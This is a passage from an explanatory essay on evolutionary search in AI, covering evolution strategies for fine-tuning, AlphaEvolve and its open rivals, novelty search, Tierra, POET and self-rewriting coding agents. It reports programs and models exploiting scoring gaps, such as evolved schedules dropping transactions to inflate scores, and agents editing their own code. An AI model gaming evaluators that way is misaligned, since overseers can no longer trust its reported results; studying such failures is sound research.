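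Hoy and colleagues found a smaller effect after training on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points while GRPO lost 1.3. Stopping at 100 steps per task instead of 300 avoided most of the decline in performance on tasks the model had learned earlier.

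*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that drift causes forgetting. It reports that, with suitable training settings, models can drift far and still keep most of their other skills, and it attributes the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. This explanation is plausible because both studies that found forgetting used only 200 examples per task. More training data should reduce forgetting if overfitting is the cause, whereas larger populations or fewer steps should reduce it if drift is the cause.

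### Where evolution has the advantage

An evolution strategy needs only a score, so it can train systems for which backpropagation has no usable derivative, such as the model made of 8-bit whole numbers. It could also work for a neural network that calls a calculator or another program partway through its computation. Evolution strategies also save memory, because the computer doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights in a setting where GRPO would have needed too much memory.

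Evolution also works well when rewards are delayed. In reinforcement learning, the network makes a random choice at every step, and the basic method uses the final score to estimate which choices helped. The variance of its gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy makes its random choices once, in the weights, so a longer task doesn't increase the variance in this way. Salimans and colleagues tested this on Pong by varying how often the network chose an action. It learned about equally fast at all four settings, in around 100 updates. Averaging over the population also reduces the effect of noisy scores, although very noisy ones still require more evaluations.

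Evolution may also be less prone to exploiting flaws in the scoring. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols unless they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't, even without the penalty. It favours weights that still score well when changed slightly, much as the NASA team favoured antennas that still worked when the wires were slightly out of place. The test covered only one task, with four runs per setting, so it is weak evidence that evolution is safer in general.

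### The role of gradient training

These advantages matter little in pretraining, where language models acquire most of their general abilities. Predicting the next word gives a score with a usable derivative, and feedback arrives at every word instead of only at the end of a long task. Backpropagation can use all this feedback to adjust billions of weights at once, while an evolution strategy reduces each candidate's performance to a single number.

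Gradient methods also dominate fine-tuning. Abdi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that all current methods of adapting language models after pretraining used gradients, and described evolution strategies as a possible alternative. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, was trained with GRPO, a gradient-based method. The successful evolutionary experiments depended on gradients too, because Qiu, Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues all began with models pretrained by backpropagation. *Neural Thickets* suggests that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region of good weights, with many improvements for particular tasks nearby. If so, 9,000 candidates were enough because gradient training had already found that region.

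## Programs mutated by language models

Qiu and colleagues used evolutionary search to change a language model. A language model can also make the changes in an evolutionary search whose candidates are computer programs. The search sends a high-scoring program to the model, which returns a modified version. These edits replace random bit flips. Joel Lehman and others showed in 2022 that this method could work. Google DeepMind applied it to open mathematical problems with FunSearch in 2023 and, on a larger scale, with AlphaEvolve in 2025.

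### The loop

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program and a few other programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, a description of the problem and any background material the user has provided.
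3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the child through the evaluator. Easy tests come first, and only children that pass them go on to the expensive ones.
5. The child and its scores go into the database.

Because the prompt contains several programs, the model can combine ideas from them, much as crossover does.

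The database is designed to keep one family of programs from taking over, the problem that slowed the genetic algorithm on R1. It uses ideas from two older methods. One divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, like the local groups in Wright's theory. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell, even if it scores worse than programs in other cells.

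FunSearch uses the same loop on a smaller scale. Novikov and colleagues compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function | whole files, in any language |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs the model writes | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
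| Language models | small | the strongest available |

### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 numbers in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs more additions. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this type that used fewer and worked for ordinary numbers.

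In such a method, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the first matrix with a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the second. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a weighted sum of the products. That makes 48 weights per multiplication, so a method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights. The method is correct for all matrices only if the weights satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

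AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights, rather than mutating the weights themselves. The initial program was a standard one that started from random weights and used gradient descent to reduce the errors in the equations. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starts on a range of matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction lets selection favor better programs even when the lowest number isn't improving. A program that reaches 49 multiplications from half its starts scores better than one that does so from a tenth of them, even though neither has reached 48.

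The winning program was the product of 15 successive mutations, some of which changed several parts of the code. The model added random noise to the weights and gradients, changed the size of the starting weights and penalised large weights. It also added a penalty, which grew during the run, for weights that were not whole or half numbers. Gradient descent only gets close to a solution, so it might produce a weight of 0.4998 instead of 0.5. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result, which ruled out methods that were only approximately right.

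The result was an exact method with 48 multiplications. Used recursively on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it needs 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, or about 12% fewer. But its weights are complex numbers. One complex multiplication can take three ordinary ones, so Strassen's method probably still takes less computation for matrices of real numbers. Novikov and colleagues also note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be used recursively. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all.

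### Effects inside Google

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve on the program that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The formula ranks the first machine higher, where processors and memory will run out together. Google tested the formula in a simulator on workloads that had not been used to evolve it, then introduced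 it everywhere. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23%. This reduced total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The work took days, compared with months for engineers. AlphaEvolve also made a routine for running a language model on GPUs 32% faster. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a Google chip, though other design software independently found the same saving. Google made these measurements itself, and the gains are small percentages of very large costs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the loop to a technique for computing on encrypted data, using Google's own chips.

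### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) expanded the list to 67 problems, including some that had been tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

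One of AlphaEvolve's successes concerns Kakeya sets. These can be defined on a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, for a prime number p, where lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The two largest terms were already known, so the improvement is small. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, converted a proof of this kind into a form that a computer can check.

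A hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on the related Nikodym sets. These sets lie in a q by q grid, and the best ones for certain values of q were known to leave out about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q·log q points. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known size. They also report that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users.

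They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach but would have taken people a long time to assemble from standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. They also acknowledge that conventional methods might have produced some of the improvements.

### Why a model needs fewer attempts

If a useful edit consists of 20 symbols, each of which could be any of 100, random typing produces it once in 10^40 attempts. A language model that gives each correct symbol a 70% chance, given the ones before it, produces the edit about once in 1,250. As on the Jump function, partial changes don't help, because a program with half a new formula usually crashes. Older genetic programming systems do far better than random typing because they mutate whole expressions instead of single symbols, but their replacements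 are still random. The language model learned which symbols belong together from human-written code, so much of the search took place before the first evaluation.

Searching for a program that generates a solution can also be easier than searching for the solution directly. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. There are 1,225 possible lines and therefore 2^1,225, or about 10^369, ways to draw them. The best solution has 175 lines but can be described briefly. It consists of five pentagons and five five-pointed stars, with the points of each numbered from 0 to 4, and point j of pentagon h is joined to point h·i + j (modulo 5) of star i. A search that adds and removes single lines can get stuck on many irregular drawings, most of which no short program would produce. Georgiev and colleagues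 say that searching for programs often requires thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search.

But generating a candidate with a language model is far slower than flipping a bit. AlphaEvolve can make up for this by evolving search programs, as it did for the matrices. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and may test millions of constructions in that time. A run that evaluates 1,000 such programs can thus test billions of constructions, so the number of programs understates the size of the search.

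A search that needs fewer programs can also test each one for longer. FunSearch is limited to about 20 minutes per program, and a million tests of that length take about 38 years of processor time. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing per program. A thousand tests of that length would take about 11 years of machine time, spread over many machines.

The choice of model affects both the number of attempts and the cost. On one problem in analysis, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one with prices 15 to 30 times as high. The cheap model beat the published result for a few dollars. But on Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

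*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of evaluations further by letting the model run its own experiments before submitting a program. On two scheduling and packing tasks, it reached the final quality of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with far fewer evaluations and at a comparable cost. It submitted 90 programs per run, compared with up to 180 for OpenEvolve, but it could run up to ten experiments before each submission, so it may have tested programs more often in total. On 12 problems that involved recovering a scientific equation from data, it found more of the correct equations than PySR, a genetic programming system with conventional random mutations.

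### How much does evolution contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve is necessary by giving the language model the same initial program every time. Results were clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Other groups have since built open versions of the system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its version matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

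Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, one of the more complex open systems, with two simple methods. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of programs from the previous round that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Neither favours better programs as parents. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Five of the problems show the range of results:

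| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
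| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across the nine problems, independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method with rounds did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The formulation of a problem had a larger effect than the choice of method. All the methods improved the bound for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Prompts also affected the results. With a prompt full of expert hints, ShinkaEvolve reached the best published circle packing in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one of three.

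These results are good evidence that small searches don't need complicated machinery, but weaker evidence about long ones. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and $20 paid for 500 to 800 generations. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and on the kissing number it remained far ahead of every method in the test, even though those methods used newer Gemini models than AlphaEvolve did. The simple methods also differ from random guessing on OneMax, because each sample comes from a model that already produces sensible programs.

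### Rankings that change with the budget

A single run is an unreliable way to compare these systems. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested OpenEvolve and two newer strategies, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times per task, with 200 programs per run and the same language model throughout. One task was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud data centres. The average scores for a single run and the best scores from all 40 were:

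| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX came last in single runs but first with 40 runs, because its results varied more and a few were very good. The best way to divide a fixed number of programs among runs also depended on the strategy. With about 800 programs in total on a scheduling task for language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 programs each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Some strategies stopped improving well before the end of a run. On another task, AdaEvolve did not improve after the first 40 programs in each run.

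That task was to order database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + total time), and there are three workloads of 100 transactions each. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, but it scheduled only one transaction from each workload. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. OpenEvolve's best program scored 4,973 by leaving out about 45 transactions from one workload. Only EvoX's best program, which scored 4,386, scheduled every transaction.

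The programs had exploited a gap in the scoring, as evolved designs for aircraft brakes and lenses had done decades earlier. Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs skipped nearly everything, so three runs would have had about a 15% chance of showing this. More runs raise the chance of finding a good program, but also of exploiting an error in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem in mathematics. When their evaluators checked a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found solutions that satisfied it at those points but not elsewhere.

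### Mutation without selection

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested a language model as a source of mutations without selection. They gave it a short program for steering a robot around a grid, asked it to modify the program, then asked it to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program and scored none of them. To measure variety, they reduced each program to its structure. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" produces a new program with the same structure, while adding a loop changes the structure.

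They used 50 different wordings of the request and three initial programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87% of these, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, so more than 93% of its mutations returned to a structure that had already occurred. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. For comparison, they ran chains in which each mutation replaced a random part of the program with random code. The average numbers of different programs and structures were:

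| Source of mutations | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 270 | 143 |
| Request for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Request for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Request for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The right wording can remove the problem, but Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict which wording would work, because similar requests often gave very different results. The model also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures.

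The experiment used one small programming language. Variety also isn't useful in itself, and most of the structures that random replacement produces are probably bad programs. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, with 72,000 candidates in total. The novelty of a model's candidates didn't predict how well its search turned out. The best models made frequent small improvements and stayed close to solutions that already scored well. Novel candidates helped only when the search remained concentrated near such solutions.

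The two findings are compatible. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study were given scores and concentrated on what worked, whereas those in the chains had no scores and returned to whatever they tended to write. A single search could refine a good program and still never try a structure that the model rarely produces. Neither experiment measures how often that happens.

### Archives and operators that learn

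Designers of these systems use islands and MAP-Elites archives because they have long expected some loss of variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally calling a cheaper model can be another partial remedy. Runs that did this sometimes did better than runs that used only an expensive model, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions, though usually worse, were different.

*SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines an archive with instructions that change during the search. The archive keeps up to 50 programs, grouped by code structure and by a description of their strategy, and a new program replaces an old one only if it beats the best in its group. A cheap model writes most of the mutations. After every 50 evaluations, it also rewrites a note of at most 500 words about which ideas are working, which have stopped producing gains and which errors recur. *SPECEVO*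 includes this note in only 35% of prompts, so that most mutations remain independent of it. Occasionally, an expensive model combines good programs from different groups if the search is going well, or proposes a kind of strategy that the archive doesn't contain if the search has stalled.

On 176 tasks, SPECEVO matched or outperformed systems that used only expensive models, at up to 80% lower cost. Ha and colleagues report that the diverse archive and the revised instructions both contributed. In ordinary evolutionary search, mutation is blind throughout, whereas SPECEVO's source of mutations improves as results come in. AlphaEvolve has a simpler version of this, in which the model generates instructions for its own prompts and the system evolves them alongside the programs.

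This answers part of the criticism. But the main comparisons in *SPECEVO* are with other evolutionary systems, while Gideoni and colleagues asked whether such systems beat repeated sampling. The strongest evidence that they do is still Novikov and colleagues' test with evolution switched off, which covered two tasks with three runs each.

### The need for an evaluator

All these systems need an automatic evaluator that can score any program the model writes. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require manual experiments. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, but Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. In mathematics, a high score may not be enough. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a discovery made by such a system needs either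 a computer-checkable proof or certification by an expert.

The score also has to reward partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it improves as two cylinders approach each other. Thompson found the same when he scored the evolved circuit by average voltages.

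Writing the evaluator can be most of the work. The problems that Georgiev and colleagues chose took only hours to set up on average, because the definition of such a problem usually supplies the score. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that best guided the system to valid solutions.

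When each candidate has to be tested in a physical experiment, the time per test limits the search, as it did for Thompson's circuit. Testing fewer candidates shortens the search. At one test a week, the 90 submissions in a run of AgenticEvolve would take less than two years. But AgenticEvolve relies on quick experiments between submissions, so it would need a fast simulation of whatever the slow test measures.

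## Artificial worlds built to keep evolving

AlphaEvolve needs a score that rewards partial progress. Such a score may be impossible to write for a goal as distant as general intelligence, because the intermediate stages of a successful search, which researchers call stepping stones, may look nothing like the result. The rucksack string 100010 was a stepping stone that the algorithm deleted, although it was one flip away from the best string.

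Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely it is that scoring progress toward it will lead the search into a dead end. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them together to get out, so a score for pulling them apart would reward the wrong movement. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, apply this to AI, arguing that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics, so the tasks have to change.

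Language models are a partial counterexample to this argument, since they acquired most of their general abilities through training on one fixed goal, predicting the next word. But people wrote the text they were trained on, and predicting it well involves a huge variety of tasks. The argument is stronger for a search that has to start without such material.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The programmer chooses a way to describe behaviour and to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k:

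novelty(x) = 1/k × Σ dist(x, μ_i)

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were very novel when they appeared. The most novel candidates become parents.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had a small neural network that could gain neurons and connections as it evolved, and only the robot's final position counted as its behaviour. They measured the difference between two robots as the square of the distance between their final positions. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (4 + 9 + 16)/3, or about 9.7. One that stops 20, 21 and 22 units away scores about 442, even if it is further from the exit.

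They compared novelty search with selection for ending up close to the exit and with random selection. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit, but in the harder one a robot had to move through areas much further from the exit before it could reach it. The numbers of successful runs were:

| Selection | Easier maze | Harder maze | Harder maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| For novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
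| For closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not reported |

On the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded. On the easier maze, it needed about 18,000 evaluations, compared with 56,000 for selection for closeness.

The last column shows how much novelty search depends on the walls. In a closed maze, a robot that keeps reaching new places has to learn to steer around obstacles, and eventually the exit is the only new place left. With two walls missing, the robot can keep finding new places in the empty area outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search also relies on a person to decide which differences in behaviour matter, which is much harder for general intelligence than for a maze.

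### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which the biologist Thomas Ray let programs evolve with no goal except to survive and reproduce. Its memory held about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself. That program's descendants competed for memory, where they put their offspring, and for processor time, which the system handed out in short turns. Once the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs in it, the system began to delete programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Random bit flips and copying errors provided the mutations. Tierra inspired Avida, which added rewards for performing logic functions.

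A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory, but it can run its neighbours' instructions. It jumps to another part of its code by searching the surrounding memory for a short pattern that marks the place. Ray's program marked its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. One bit flip can turn the first marker into the second. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring have no copying routine. They can still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, which makes them parasites.

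Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions that the system executed. Programs 79 instructions long then evolved resistance to them, and parasites 51 instructions long evolved that could overcome it. Later programs took over the parasites' processors to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours evolved next, followed by cheats 27 instructions long that exploited this cooperation. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

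The parasites also kept the population varied. Ray started one experiment with programs of 20 different sizes and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When Ray repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

In 1991 Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended, but he later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra always reaches a permanent standstill after a long period of adaptation. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each genome affects behaviour, to measure whether Tierra's programs became more complex. Tierra has 32 different instructions. If 32^20 versions of an 80-instruction program all behave the same way, the choice of 20 instructions makes no difference, so the program's complexity is 60.

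In a run of 6 billion instructions, some programs grew to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. Ray's original program had a complexity of about 70, the highest of the 26 types that Standish analysed. A type that first appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only 34. Most of the extra instructions did nothing important.

Ray then spread Tierra across a network of computers, so that programs could benefit from finding idle machines. The first program in this version had two types of "cell", one for copying and one for collecting data about other machines. The data-collecting type later evolved into two types. Ray saw this as a first sign of the kind of change that produced complex animals. Standish judged that the project had not yet achieved the growth in complexity that was its goal.

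### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

Ray's programs evolved in response to one another, but the rules of their world stayed the same. POET also evolves the tasks. It starts with a two-legged simulated robot on flat ground, controlled by a neural network with fewer than 3,000 weights. A few numbers describe each obstacle course, including the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and steps, and its roughness. POET keeps up to 20 courses, each paired with one network, and repeats three operations:

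1. It makes altered copies of courses that their walkers can already handle. It accepts a new course only if a current network scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial, and it gives priority to unusual ones.
2. It trains each network on its own course, using an evolution strategy with 512 noisy copies per step.
3. From time to time, it tests the networks on one another's courses. If another network does better on a course, a copy of it replaces the one there.

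The third operation can unexpectedly improve a network by moving it to a harder course and back. In one run, a network had learned to move along flat ground in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy gradually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

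Wang and colleagues chose five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new networks directly on each one with the same evolution strategy. A score of 230 counted as a solution. Each attempt could run for up to 16,000 steps, or about 8 million evaluations, but the best of five attempts on each course scored only between 13.6 and 39.6. The networks typically learned to walk to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because falling over lost them 100 points.

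They also tried training networks on a series of courses that gradually became more like the target. This often worked on the easiest of three groups of difficult courses, but not on the other two. When they ran POET without transfers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The target courses were ones POET had already solved, and it can't be relied on to solve a course that somebody else chooses. The gradual training also received only as much computation as POET had spent on the direct line leading to each target, excluding what it spent on the other courses it was training at the same time. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and up to 258 million evaluations for training alone. Still, the results without transfers are good evidence that skills from other courses helped, because that comparison doesn't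 depend on the choice of targets.

POET can't keep evolving indefinitely either, because it can only vary a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original version still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### What counts as open-ended

Standish notes that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although a system could keep producing new forms without becoming more complex. Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a different definition in 2024. According to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), they call a system open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. Television static doesn't qualify because there is nothing to learn from it, and a repeating pattern doesn't qualify because it soon stops being new. The definition depends on the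 observer, so a person might lose interest in POET's obstacle courses while a program that compares gap widths still counts them as novel.

Jeff Clune, a senior author on both the POET and Darwin Gödel Machine papers, proposed in 2019 that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms". An automatic, open-ended search would produce advanced AI, instead of people designing it piece by piece. POET automates the invention of training tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine automates part of the AI's design.

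### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead. Each candidate is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions. Only the surrounding program evolves.

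The first agent could only run commands and view or edit whole files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. This agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks, even if it scores worse than its parent.

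After 80 iterations, the best agent could view files by line, replace specific passages, and make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Zhang and colleagues measured the gains on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real programming problems in Python, and Polyglot covers several languages:

| Benchmark | Evolved on | Language model in the test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
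| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | not stated | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | not stated | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The improvements carried over to other models and, to varying degrees, to the other benchmark, so they were not just specific to one set of tasks. The best agent still needed to be tested on new tasks. It scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, probably because the winning score in a search tends to overstate the winner's ability.

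Two controls tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified code. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, and each change built on the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. The line leading to its best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. The archive had kept these two as possible starting points for later versions.

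A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced fewer than six new agents a day. Thompson's chip experiment had tested 17,280 circuits a day, but its changes were random, whereas a language model wrote the changes to these agents. The language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually rewrite the code that trains it, but they left this out because of the cost. They also did not let agents change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

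Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that they have improved in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since a high-scoring agent may not have the best descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

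In all the systems that came before these, people had set important limits on what could evolve:

| System | What evolves | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search in the maze | the robot's neural network | the maze and the measure of behaviour |
| Tierra | self-copying programs | the instruction set, the memory and the rules for deleting programs |
| POET | obstacle courses and walkers' weights | the robot's body, the kinds of obstacle and the scoring |
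| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools, instructions and working methods | the language model, the benchmarks and the rules for the archive |

### Why artificial evolution has stalled

Ray estimated that evolved digital organisms had contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information. The genome of *E. coli* can hold about 9 million bits, at two bits per DNA letter. Researchers have offered several explanations for this gap.

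One explanation is that artificial worlds have had too little computation. At the speed of Ray's original program, the 6 billion instructions in Standish's run would allow only about 7 million births, less than 2% of the new cells that one of Lenski's flasks produces in a day. Standish warned that the run was not especially long and that real complexity might take much longer to appear. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* provides some direct evidence that size matters. Channon varied the maximum number of neurons per organism and the size of an artificial world, which limits its population, and concluded that the complexity of the most complex organisms could keep growing as the system was scaled up. But Ray was certain that enlarging the original Tierra would not be enough to prevent a standstill. More computation probably helps only if something new can still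 evolve in the world.

Standish reports a common view that Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a simple environment and then exhaust its possibilities. The best evidence for this is that Avida's programs became more complex once researchers added tasks with rewards. POET also supports it, since new courses led to skills that direct training didn't find. However, people had to define Avida's tasks and POET's kinds of obstacle. Tierra's programs created new challenges for one another, but this worked only for a while. None of these experiments shows how to build an environment that keeps creating useful challenges by itself.

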